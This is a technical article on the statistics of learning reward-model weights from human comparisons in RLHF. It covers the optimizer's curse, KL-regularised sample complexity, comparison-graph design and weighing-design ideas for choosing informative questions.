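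*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are each truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

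In 2007, Smith and Winkler published corrected figures for options whose true values differ, because an error in their original simulation had made the disappointment look smaller. We added the last column, which multiplies the gap by the probability of a wrong choice. This gives a lower limit on the expected loss, because picking the worst of the three options loses twice the gap.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of correct choice | Expected loss, at least |
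|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 |

Disappointment, the gap between forecast and outcome, is largest when all the options are equally good, and in that case no reward is lost by choosing one over another. A large gap shows that the weight estimates are noisy, but it doesn't show that a better option was available.

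Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. Over the ball, dividing every estimated weight by 1 + r brings the forecast into line with the outcome, but the program still picks the same option because the direction of ŵ doesn't change. An adjustment can improve the choice only if it scales some weights differently from others, for example because they were estimated from fewer labels.

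### Choosing from a short list

Many systems choose from a short list, such as a few drafts of an answer. Small errors in the weights usually don't change the choice, because the best draft still gets the highest score. Larger errors can give a worse draft the highest score, and the loss then jumps from zero to the full difference in quality between the two drafts.

Answers A and B from the first section have rewards of 5.0 and 4.5 and the query vector (1, −2, 1). The error in their estimated reward difference is e₁ − 2e₂ + e₃, which has variance 6σ²d/n. With 100 labels for the three weights, the typical error is 0.42, and the system wrongly picks B about 12% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.06. With 1,000 labels, the typical error is 0.13, and the system picks B about once in 10,000 times. For a fixed reward gap, the expected loss falls much faster than 1/n.

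But some gaps are small, and no one knows in advance which. If the typical error in the estimated difference is s, the expected loss is greatest when the true gap is about 0.75s, where it is 0.17s. This worst-case loss is proportional to s, so it falls only as 1/√n.

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves a general version for linear objectives with flat-sided option sets, where the best option is always at a corner. If no option is longer than B, the expected loss is at most 2B times the expected length of the error vector. This limit can be very loose. The proof also covers the unit ball, where, with 20 attributes and a weight vector of length 1, the limit is about 1.26 but the actual loss is about 0.155.

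Corners also appear when a planner divides a budget under a linear reward, because the best plan gives everything to the attribute with the largest weight. If the two largest weights are 1.0 and 0.9, an error that reverses their order moves the entire budget to the wrong attribute and loses 0.1 of reward per unit of budget. The planner with logarithmic welfare would have shifted only a few per cent of the budget. The second-order approximation fails under a linear reward because the best plan jumps from one corner to another instead of moving gradually.

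When averaged over many choices, the loss can again be second-order in the error. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the reward difference between two options varies evenly across cases, and the only unknown is the point where the better option changes. If the estimate of that point is off by θ, the system chooses wrongly only in cases within θ of a tie, and each of those mistakes loses little reward. The average loss is θ²/2, which comes to σ²/(2n) with n observations. They prove that faster rates hold more generally when near-ties are rare enough.

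A popular alternative skips the estimate and looks directly for the rule that would have performed best on the data. In the same example, its loss fell roughly as n to the power −0.67, while the loss from estimating and then choosing fell as n to the power −1.02. If the model is correct, estimating weights by least squares and then acting on them can therefore be the better method, even though least squares does not take the decision into account.

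The same averaging applies to options scored on many attributes. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, picking the option with the highest estimated reward achieves 1/√(1 + r) of the possible improvement over picking at random. This is the same formula as for the ball, and it holds for any number of options. With 50 weights of size 1, the system ranks 7% of pairs wrongly but loses only 2.4% of the possible improvement, because most of those pairs are nearly tied.

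All this assumes that the labels cover the relevant attributes about equally. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-option problem in which acting on the standard estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected. They recommend a pessimistic rule that scores each option by the lowest reward still plausible given the data, which lowers the scores of options that the comparisons cover poorly. The rule's loss falls as 1/√n in the four-option problem. In general, if the data cover the best option well, its loss is of order √(d/n), and they prove that no method has a better worst case, apart from constant factors. That loss is first-order in the prediction error, whose square is of order d/n.

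### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train language models with RLHF usually don't let training maximise the learned reward without restraint. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response, and the reference policy is the model's policy before this stage of training. Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small change in a reward then changes the probabilities only slightly, so the sudden jumps between options disappear.

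For small errors, the loss in this regularised objective is about the variance of the reward errors across the policy's responses, divided by 2β. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, β is 1 and A's true reward is 0.5 higher than B's. The best policy then picks A 62% of the time. Overestimating the difference by 0.2 raises this to 67% and lowers the objective by 0.0045. Overestimating it by 0.4 lowers the objective by 0.017, nearly four times as much.

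Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) used this curvature in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* to show that regularised learning needs fewer labels than earlier analyses implied. Those analyses required on the order of 1/ε² labels to bring the loss below ε. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to the order of 1/(βε) when ε is small, and prove that every method needs at least the smaller of the two orders in the worst case. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the requirement falls from 10,000 labels to 1,000, ignoring constants and the size of the reward model. At ε = 0.1, both formulas give 100.

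For a linear reward with d weights, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to d, so the loss is of order d/(βn) with regularisation and √(d/n) without it. In the running example with 20 attributes, again ignoring constants, these are 0.02 and 0.14 if β is 1. If β is 0.1, the loss with regularisation rises to 0.2, which is no longer an improvement on 0.14.

The result requires the reference policy to produce responses varied enough to reveal errors in any of the weights. For comparisons, the required number of labels also contains a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward; if B is 5, this factor is about 150. Zhao and colleagues say this factor arises because the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities is nearly flat for large differences.

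The loss changes from first-order to second-order when the errors become smaller than β. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for multi-step problems in which the rewards are known and the program has to learn how its actions change the situation. One step of the proof considers two possible worlds that differ only in how long each action tends to keep the program in a rewarding state, so a different action is best in each. Whatever policy the program adopts, its losses in the two worlds add up to at least 2β log cosh(g/(2β)), where g is the difference in value between the actions. With β = 1, doubling g from 0.2 to 0.4 makes this lower bound about four times as large, raising it from 0.01 to 0.04. Doubling g from 10 to 20 only a little more than doubles the bound, from 8.6 to 18.6.

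Liu also finds that the best way to divide a fixed number of samples is to give each unknown a share proportional to the square root of its contribution to the loss. The same rule applies to splitting labels among attributes of unequal importance. If only a few unknowns matter, an even split can multiply the loss by as much as the number of unknowns.

These faster rates are for the regularised objective, which also counts closeness to the reference policy as a benefit. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that a method with a very low regularised loss may do poorly on plain reward. In the example with answers A and B, even a policy with perfect weights picks the worse answer 38% of the time when β is 1. This loses 0.19 of plain reward, about forty times the 0.0045 lost to estimation error.

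Developers could lower β to recover that reward, but then the errors are no longer small compared with β. Liu shows that if regularisation is used only to approximate the unregularised optimum to within ε, β has to be so small that the number of samples needed is again of order 1/ε². *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that with very strong regularisation, the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's regularised loss is at most 1/(8β), or 0.025 when β is 5. A project with that β and a target loss of 0.025 could skip the labels, but its model would behave almost exactly as it did before training.

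## What is proved about learning weights from comparisons

The error figures so far mostly assume that people reply with numbers, such as how much better one answer is than another. Most labels in RLHF are choices between two answers, which need a different estimator. The usual one is maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, rather than averaging replies. Shah and colleagues prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the d²/n rate also holds for choices and that no estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The worked figures in this section are our own calculations unless we name a source.

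### From item qualities to reward weights

The paper is about ranking d items, such as chess players or search results. Each item j has an unknown quality w_j, and each label records which of two items won. Item j beats item k with probability F((w_j − w_k)/σ), where F is a known curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model and a cumulative normal curve in the Thurstone model. In the Thurstone model, a person perceives the difference in quality plus a normally distributed error and picks whichever item seems better.

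Every theorem about item qualities also applies to reward weights when each question trades one unit of one attribute against one unit of another. For example, a rater might compare two answers that are identical except that one has an extra unit of accuracy and the other an extra unit of brevity. The difference in their rewards is the accuracy weight minus the brevity weight, so the mathematics is the same as for comparing two items.

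These questions can determine only the differences between weights, because adding the same amount to every weight changes no answer. Shah and colleagues therefore require the weights to add up to zero. This doesn't affect how items are ranked, but whether it affects predicted reward differences depends on the options. Answers A and B from the first section have the query vector (1, −2, 1), whose entries add up to zero. Their reward difference is (w₁ − w₂) + (w₃ − w₂) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so one-for-one trades are enough to predict it. If one answer is more accurate than another but otherwise the same, the reward difference is w₁ itself, which can't be learned from such trades. A project can fix this by treating "no change" as one more item, with a known weight of zero. Comparing each attribute only with "no change" is the same as asking about each weight separately.

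The theorems apply when the project chooses its questions in advance and the questions link all the attributes, directly or through other attributes. Every weight must also lie between −B and B for some known B, and F must be strongly log-concave, meaning that the curve −log F bends upwards by at least a fixed amount γ over every reward difference that can occur. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this last condition.

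Without the bound B, the worst-case error is infinite. Under the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 1, an option that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and it wins all of 100 comparisons with probability 51%. An option that is better by 10 wins 99.995% of the time, and it wins all 100 with probability 99.5%. Someone who sees 100 wins out of 100 therefore can't tell whether the difference is 5, 10 or 1,000.

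### The two rates

Shah and colleagues measure the error in two ways. The prediction error is the average, over the questions asked, of the squared error in the estimated reward difference. In the worst case it is of order

σ²d/n

for any set of pairs that links all the attributes. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, and no estimator has a better one. Large misses are rare: the chance that the error exceeds t times the paper's upper bound is at most e⁻ᵗ, which is below 1% for t = 5.

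The summed squared error of the weights depends on which pairs the project asks about. For every choice of pairs, the worst case is at least of order σ²d²/n, and maximum likelihood guarantees at most the order of

σ²d/(λ₂n)

Here λ₂ is the second smallest eigenvalue of L, the Laplacian of the comparison graph. This graph has a dot for each attribute and a line between two dots whenever some question trades one attribute against the other. L is the information matrix divided by n. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because the questions give no evidence about the common level of the weights. Leaving that level aside, λ₂ measures the evidence that an average question gives about the combination of weights that the questions measure worst.

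The upper bound follows from the prediction error, which is a sum of squared errors in different combinations of weights, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue for the common level is zero and the others are at least λ₂, so the summed squared error of the weights is at most the prediction error divided by λ₂. Each query vector has squared length 2, so the d − 1 non-zero eigenvalues add up to 2, and λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1). When λ₂ is close to this maximum, the upper bound is of order σ²d²/n and matches the lower bound.

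### Why no estimator does better

Shah and colleagues give the proof in an appendix. It uses Fano's method, which treats estimation as the problem of identifying the right candidate from a set. The set contains many weight vectors, any two of them at least δ apart, and one of them generates the labels. An estimator whose error was always below δ/2 could identify that vector, because it would be the one nearest to the estimate. If the labels contain too little information to identify the vector, no estimator can be that accurate.

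The number of candidates can grow exponentially with d, since each of the d coordinates can be high or low. For 40 attributes, the proof uses about 150,000 candidates. Identifying one of M candidates requires information on the order of log M, which here is proportional to d.

Labels can distinguish two candidates only if the candidates predict different choices. The information in n labels is at most about nδ²/σ², where δ² is the average squared difference between the two candidates' predictions on the questions asked. When nδ²/σ² is well below d, the labels don't provide enough information, so no method can reduce the squared error below the order of σ²d/n.

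Now let δ be the distance between the weights themselves. Each question involves only two of the d weights, so the candidates can be δ apart while the squared difference between their predictions averages only about δ²/d. The labels then contain information of order nδ²/(σ²d), which is too little when δ² is well below σ²d²/n. One factor of d comes from the number of weights to determine, and the other from each question involving only two of them.

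This argument shows how the error grows with d and n, but says little about its size. For 40 attributes, the proof guarantees a summed squared error of only about 0.00001 × σ²d²/n, divided by a further constant that depends on F. The upper bounds are loose as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model with B = σ = 1, the terms that depend on F make the upper bound on the prediction error about 1,200 times the lower bound, before counting the unspecified numerical constants. (The example values that the paper prints for these terms don't follow from its definitions, so we recomputed them.)

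### Which trade-offs to ask about

If each annotator states how much more a unit of one attribute is worth than a unit of another, the earlier formula for least squares gives a summed squared error of

σ² tr(L†)/n

where tr(L†) is the sum of 1/λ over the non-zero eigenvalues of L. Shah and colleagues prove that no method improves on this by more than a constant factor. They conjecture that the error for comparisons depends on the graph in the same way.

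The table below gives tr(L†) for four graphs when the project divides its labels evenly among the questions. The last column gives the rates that Shah and colleagues prove for comparisons.

| Graph | Questions | tr(L†), d = 10 | tr(L†), d = 40 | Proven rate for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair of attributes | 40.5 | 760.5 | d²/n |
| Star | One attribute against each of the others | 72.9 | 1,483 | d²/n |
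| Barbell | Every pair within each half of the list, and one pair across | 102.9 | 4,896 | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Path | Each attribute against the next in the list | 148.5 | 10,394 | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |

With 40 attributes, 1,000 labels and σ = 1, the summed squared error is 0.76 for the complete graph and 10.4 for the path. Going from 10 attributes to 40 multiplies the error by 19 for the complete graph and by 70 for the path.

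The star is a natural design when one attribute is easy to trade against all the others, as money is in many surveys. Its error is about twice that of the complete graph but scales at the same rate.

The barbell could easily arise by accident. Suppose 20 attributes describe an answer's style and 20 its safety, and separate teams write the questions for each group. They cover all 380 trade-offs within the two groups but add only one question that trades style against safety. If the project divides 1,000 labels evenly, that question gets two or three of them, and the level of all the style weights relative to all the safety weights depends on those few answers. Giving it 88 labels instead would cut the summed squared error from 4.9 to 1.3, because taking the extra labels from the other 380 questions adds little error.

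A complete graph of 40 attributes requires 780 different questions, so a budget of 1,000 labels is barely enough to ask each one once. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend expanders, which have the same d²/n rate as the complete graph. In an expander, each attribute is connected to only a few others, but the graph has no bottleneck like the single link in the barbell.

They leave open whether a hypercube does as well, since their upper bound for it contains an extra factor of log d. In a hypercube of 32 attributes, each attribute trades against five others, for 80 questions in total. The formula for numerical replies gives 591 for the hypercube and 480.5 for the complete graph, which has 496 questions. If the conjecture about comparisons is right, the extra log factor comes from the proof, not the design.

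### Why the two rates differ

With numerical replies and least squares, the mean squared prediction error is σ²(d − 1)/n for every graph that links all the attributes. For 40 attributes, 1,000 labels and σ = 1, this is 0.039, or a typical error of about 0.2 per question, whether the questions form a path or a complete graph. The two designs would therefore look equally good if a project tested its fitted weights on new answers to the same questions.

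The path and the complete graph differ once the system faces other options. In the path, the trade-off between the first attribute and the last has a typical error of 1.2, because no question compares them and the program has to add up 39 noisy estimates along the chain. In the complete graph, the typical error is still 0.2. If one option has an extra unit of each of the first 20 attributes and another has an extra unit of each of the last 20, the typical error in the estimated reward difference is 0.9 with the complete graph and 14 with the path.

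For the complete graph, the error increases from 0.2 to 0.9, but the reward differences also grow. If the true weights vary independently around a common mean with variance s², the average squared reward difference is 2s² for a one-for-one trade and 40s² for the two options that differ in all 40 attributes. The squared error and the squared reward difference both rise twentyfold, so the relative error stays the same.

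So the d/n rate is relevant when the system's options resemble the questions, and it can also be a fair guide when the questions cover all combinations of weights evenly. The error in the weights matters more when the system chooses among options outside the range of the questions, especially if the questions gave little evidence about some combination of weights. A system that maximises reward may well choose such an option, since the one with the highest estimated reward can be unlike anything annotators saw.

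### Simulations and tests with human workers

Shah and colleagues simulated the Thurstone model with B = σ = 1, using lists of d = 8, 16, 32 and 64 items and from n = 128 to n = 8,192 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The summed squared error fell in proportion to 1/n. When they divided the error by d², the curves for the four list lengths converged, as the theory predicts.

They also simulated the four graphs in the table above, generating the true qualities in six ways, some deliberately unfavourable to a particular graph. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, which stayed proportional to d²/n even in the cases designed to be hard for them. The constant in front of d²/n was never more than about 9, so the large gap between the proven bounds comes from the proofs.

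A large-sample calculation gives a similar range. When two options are equally good, a choice under the Thurstone model carries 64% as much information as a numerical reply with the same noise. The share falls to 13% when the true difference is 2σ, the largest possible in the simulations, and to less than 0.1% at 4σ. The error from comparisons should therefore be 1.6 to 7.6 times the error from numerical replies. This gives a constant of 0.8 to 3.8 for the complete graph and 1.6 to 7.6 for the star.

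Shah and colleagues tested the graphs in three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or the distances between pairs of cities. For each task, they recruited 140 workers and randomly assigned each to one of five graphs: complete, expander, grid, barbell or path. They then estimated the qualities from the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. The complete graph performed best and the path worst, in line with the theory.

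These experiments support the advice about graphs, but they don't test reward weights. Trading a unit of accuracy against a unit of courtesy is less familiar than judging which of two people looks older, and people's answers to questions about such trade-offs may fit the model less well. Shah and colleagues note that a poorly fitting model can make the predictions about graphs inaccurate.

### Ratings, comparisons and choices among several options

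The summed squared error is of order d²/n whether people rate items one at a time or compare them, so having more attributes or a larger budget doesn't favour either method. A project can therefore choose between them by looking only at the noise in each and the range of the weights.

The theorems leave a wide range of cases undecided, but the large-sample calculation narrows it. Let σ_c be the noise in a single rating. Rating each weight separately gives a total error of σ_c²d²/n. Comparing all pairs under the Thurstone model gives about 0.79σ²d²/n if the weights are nearly equal, so comparisons have the lower error when σ is below about 1.13σ_c. If people compared two things by rating both and subtracting, σ would be about 1.41σ_c, and ratings would have the lower error. Comparisons therefore need to be about 20% less noisy than subtracted ratings, and even less noisy if the weights differ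 widely, because a comparison gives less information when its outcome is easier to predict.

Shah and colleagues tested this by estimating item qualities from either five people's ratings or five people's comparisons. The squared errors below are per item, with qualities scaled so that the largest true one has size 1. Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

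| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order than ratings in all three tasks and clearly smaller errors for distances. For spelling mistakes, the two methods had almost the same squared error. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the raw answers, which had an error rate of 40% for comparisons and 42% for ratings.

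The explanation works less well for distances. This version of the work gives raw error rates of 17% for comparisons and 20% for ratings, but *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* gives 46% for ratings. A tau of 0.085 means the order estimated from ratings was hardly better than random, which fits an error rate of 46% better than one of 20%.

A project can also show people more than two options and ask them to pick the best. Shah and colleagues prove that for a fixed number m of options, this changes only the constants, so the lowest achievable prediction error is still of order d/n and the lowest achievable weight error is still of order d²/n.

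The gain in the constant is also small. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to several options, picking the best of m roughly equal options gives 2(1 − 1/m) times as much information as a comparison of two. That is 1.33 times for three options, 1.5 times for four, and always less than 2. Reading four answers takes longer than reading two, so asking only for the best of four would probably waste annotators' time.

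Labelers give more information per answer read when they rank several answers than when they compare separate pairs. Ranking four roughly equal answers gives as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons. The ranking also implies an order for six pairs, but counting these as six independent labels would overstate the evidence by more than half. InstructGPT's developers trained their reward model on such pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that training on these pairs still converges to the right weights, but that fitting the ranking as a whole gives a smaller variance when there are many labels.

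### Any linear reward

Real answers rarely differ by exactly one unit in each of two attributes. Zhu and colleagues extend the prediction result to linear rewards with arbitrary query vectors, and they point out that the problem of ranking items is a special case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of the prediction error is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

plus a small correction when the data leave some combination of weights unmeasured. The constant C doesn't depend on d or n. This is the √(d/n) rate, and squaring it gives d/n again.

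The γ in this formula becomes very small when reward differences can be large. Raising the largest possible difference from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound on the prediction error by almost 900. As with the bound B earlier, this is because a comparison carries little information when one option is almost always chosen.

Zhu and colleagues measure error in a norm set by the data, so errors in combinations of weights that the questions rarely test add little to the total. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the more accurate answer was also the more detailed one in 900 pairs and the less detailed one in the other 100. With numerical replies and σ = 1, the average prediction error is d/n = 0.002, but it is 0.0011 for the common kind of pair and 0.01 for the rare kind. If the system later chooses mainly between accurate short answers and inaccurate detailed ones, its prediction error will be five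 times the average for the data.

When the data barely cover an option, its estimated reward can be badly wrong even when the error in this norm is small. This is why acting on the plain estimate fails in the four-option problem from the previous section.

Zhu and colleagues' bound on the loss from their pessimistic rule multiplies √(d/n) by a coverage factor, which is large when the data say little about the best option. The loss grows as √(d/n) only if this factor stays constant as attributes are added. With one-for-one trades over a complete graph, the factor for an option that trades one attribute for another is √(d − 1), or about 6.2 with 40 attributes. The bound is then of order d/√n and its square is d²/n, so the two papers agree. The coverage factor contains the factor of d that seems to be missing from √(d/n). Questions that vary many attributes at once can keep the coverage factor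 small (see "Questions that inform several weights at once").

### Newer bounds

The lower bound of Shah and colleagues applies to every estimator, so none can improve on the d/n rate under the same assumptions. Later work can still tighten the constants, cover other kinds of reward, or add an assumption that makes the problem easier.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives d/n as the best possible rate for prediction error in general, but shows that the rate falls to k log(d/k)/n if only k of the d weights are nonzero. With d = 4,096 and k = 40, k log(d/k) is about 185, which reduces the rate by a factor of about 22, ignoring constants.

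The estimator that achieves this rate has to search every possible set of k weights, and there are 658,008 ways to choose 5 attributes out of 40. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Its rate is k log(d)/n if the data satisfy a further condition on their eigenvalues, and √(k log(d)/n) otherwise.

The assumption that most weights are zero may not suit reward models. Designers who choose 40 attributes by hand presumably expect most of them to matter. Nobody chooses the 4,096 numbers inside a language model by hand, but a quality such as courtesy could easily be spread across hundreds of them, leaving few weights at zero.

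The constants are also still large. With the example values that Yao and colleagues give for the Bradley-Terry model, the constant in front of k log(d/k)/n is about 1,300. For 5 non-zero weights out of 40 and 1,000 comparisons, the bound on the prediction error is about 13, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 4 in that example.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the √(d/n) order for linear rewards but replaces the unspecified constant with an explicit one. With 40 weights, 1,000 comparisons and reward differences of at most 2, the bound on the prediction error is 6.5 at 95% confidence. The large-sample calculation for the Bradley-Terry model gives an expected error between 0.16 and 0.38, so the bound is still too loose for planning a budget.

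Chen and colleagues' main improvement is for non-linear rewards, where the attributes themselves can change during training. Zhu and colleagues' bound for this case contains a term that doesn't shrink however many labels a project collects. The newer bound shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows, if the comparisons give some evidence about every combination of the parameters and the reward function satisfies certain smoothness conditions.

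## Questions that inform several weights at once

The d²/n rate arises when each question informs one weight, or one trade-off between two. If a question varies many attributes together, one label can improve every estimate. In the 1940s, statisticians worked out how much this helps when weighing objects on a balance. We calculated the figures in this section unless we name a source.

### Weighing objects together

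Suppose someone has eight objects, a pan balance and time for eight weighings. The balance shows the weight in the left pan minus the weight in the right pan, plus a random error with variance σ². Weighing each object alone gives eight estimates, each with variance σ². If all eight objects go on the balance every time, in a suitable pattern, the variance of each estimate falls to σ²/8.

Harold Hotelling posed this problem in 1944. Ogawa explains in *A Remark on the Efficiency of the Designs of Weighing Experiments* (1951) that Hotelling looked for the best linear unbiased estimates, which are the most accurate unbiased estimates that can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the readings. The method is easiest to follow with four objects, A to D, whose weights are a to d.

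| Weighing | Left pan | Right pan | Reading without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | empty | a + b + c + d |
| 2 | A, B | C, D | a + b − c − d |
| 3 | A, C | B, D | a − b + c − d |
| 4 | A, D | B, C | a − b − c + d |

Adding the four readings gives 4a, because b, c and d each appear twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so they cancel. Dividing by 4 gives the estimate of a. The estimate of b is the sum of readings 1 and 2 minus the sum of readings 3 and 4, all divided by 4. Each estimate combines four readings, whose errors have a total variance of 4σ², and dividing by 4 divides that variance by 16. Each estimate therefore has a variance of σ²/4, compared with σ² when the objects are weighed singly. If one reading is too high by 0.4, every estimate shifts by 0.1.

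Writing 1 for the left pan and −1 for the right turns the pattern into a Hadamard matrix, a square array in which any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows. That is why the other objects cancel. With n weighings and d objects, each object's variance is σ²/n and the sum is

summed squared error = σ²d/n

which equals the lower limit derived earlier for questions that vary every attribute by one unit. Mood (1946), in *On Hotelling's Weighing Problem*, used Hadamard matrices to solve the pan-balance problem almost completely.

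Hadamard matrices with more than two rows exist only when the number of rows is a multiple of four. Someone with five objects and eight weighings can use five columns of the eight-row matrix. When the number of weighings isn't a multiple of four, statisticians have to search for the best pattern. Galil and Kiefer (1980), in *D-Optimum Weighing Designs*, found some of these patterns with a computer, including one for 9 objects in 11 weighings.

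A spare column can also measure a bias in the balance. In the eight-object pattern in the University of Toronto's *An elegant design due to Hotelling* (2006), object 8 is in the left pan every time. If there are only seven objects, the eighth column is spare and estimates any constant amount by which the balance favours the left. For human labels, this bias could be a habit of preferring the answer on the left of the screen.

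A spring balance has one pan, so an object can add to a reading but never subtract from it. Mood found that the variance per object is then of order 4σ²/N for N weighings, four times the figure for a pan balance. This is because moving an object on or off a spring balance changes the reading by the object's weight, while moving it between the pans of a pan balance changes the reading by twice its weight, and information grows with the square of the change. With three objects, weighing the pairs AB, AC and BC gives each object a variance of 3σ²/4, only a little better than the σ² from weighing them singly. Mood also found that some of the most efficient spring-balance designs need as many weighings as there are ways to choose half of the objects, which is 184,756 for 20 objects.

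### From objects to answers

Comparing two answers is like weighing objects on a pan balance. Each attribute is an object, and its unknown weight is the reward weight. The attribute goes in the left pan if the left answer has one more unit of it, and in the right pan if the right answer does. If every attribute is either present or absent, an overall rating of a single answer is closer to a spring balance.

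Take the earlier weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.4 for brevity and 0.3 for courtesy. The last three columns of the four-object pattern give four query vectors:

| Accuracy | Brevity | Courtesy | True reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.1 |

Adding the first two differences, subtracting the last two and dividing by 4 gives the accuracy weight, 4.0/4 = 1.0. If annotators report each difference with noise of variance σ², the estimate of each weight has variance σ²/4 after four labels. If each question covered only one weight, four labels would provide two for one weight and one for each of the other two.

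Answers from a language model usually differ in many attributes, so pairs that differ in only one are often harder to produce. To get pairs that follow a chosen pattern of differences, developers can generate many answers, score them on every attribute and pick pairs whose score differences have the right combination of signs.

The pattern need not be exact if replies are plentiful. For 50 attributes and 1,000 numerical replies with σ = 1, a Hadamard pattern gives a summed squared error of 0.05, random signs give about 0.053, and asking about one weight at a time gives 2.5. With only 100 replies, a Hadamard pattern gives 0.5 and random signs give about 1.0. Most of the improvement comes from varying many attributes at once, and an exact pattern matters mainly when there are only a few replies per weight.

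### When choices become predictable

A choice between two answers shows only which one the annotator prefers, whereas a balance measures the difference in weight between its two pans. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one choice is the query vector times its transpose, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a pair with very different rewards to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

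Varying many attributes at once can make pairs lopsided. Suppose every weight is 1 and two answers differ by one unit in each of d attributes, with random signs. The reward difference is a sum of d terms that are each 1 or −1, so its typical size is √d, or about 7 for 50 attributes. A choice is informative only when this difference is within a few units of zero, and the share of such pairs falls as 1/√d. The average of p(1 − p) is about 1/√(2πd) when d is large. So n labels are worth about as much as n/√d labels on evenly matched pairs, and putting that number into the d/n rate gives

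summed squared error of order d / (n/√d) = d^1.5/n

This rate, d^1.5/n, is our own estimate and assumes many labels per weight. It falls between the d²/n of separate questions and the d/n of a balance. The table compares three ways of choosing 1,000 pairs, using the large-sample variance for the Bradley-Terry model.

| Attributes (d) | One attribute differs | All differ, random signs | All differ, best mix of signs |
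|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 0.49 |

The last column uses evenly matched pairs. For 20 and 50 attributes, about a third of the pairs in the best mix are exact ties, in which half of the differences favour each answer. In the other two-thirds, the rewards differ by 2. The mix can't consist only of ties, because a tie remains a tie when every weight is doubled, so ties give no information about the length of the weight vector. The total for this mix is about 10d/n, which restores the d/n rate. However, 1,000 choices about 50 attributes are too few for the large-sample formula to be accurate, so the actual errors would be larger than those in the table, especially with random signs.

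Picking evenly matched pairs requires some knowledge of the weights the project is trying to learn, but rough guesses are enough to start with. If the guesses for 50 weights are each independently off by about 0.3, pairs that look tied will typically differ by about 2 units of reward. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.15, compared with 0.055 for random signs and 0.25 for true ties. A project could therefore begin with random pairs, fit the weights and use the fitted weights to choose better pairs.

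Choices stay informative without this effort if the weights shrink as attributes are added. Predictable choices are a problem mainly when each new attribute increases the typical reward difference between two such answers. If the weight vector has length 1, that difference is 1 for any number of attributes, and p(1 − p) averages about 0.21. With 50 attributes and random signs, 1,000 choices then give a summed squared error of about 0.24, compared with about 10 for separate questions.

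### How many differences a person can judge

The calculations so far also assume that annotators judge fifty differences as reliably as one. Economists and market researchers run choice experiments, in which people choose between products or policies that differ in several attributes. People's answers tend to become less consistent as more attributes differ.

If noise grows quickly enough with the number of attributes that differ, the best question varies only some of them. Suppose the noise variance of a numerical reply is 1 + (k/10)², where k is the number of attributes that differ. With 50 attributes and 1,000 replies, the lowest possible summed squared error is 2.5 when one attribute differs, 0.5 when ten do and 1.3 when all fifty do. Ten is the best number under this invented formula.

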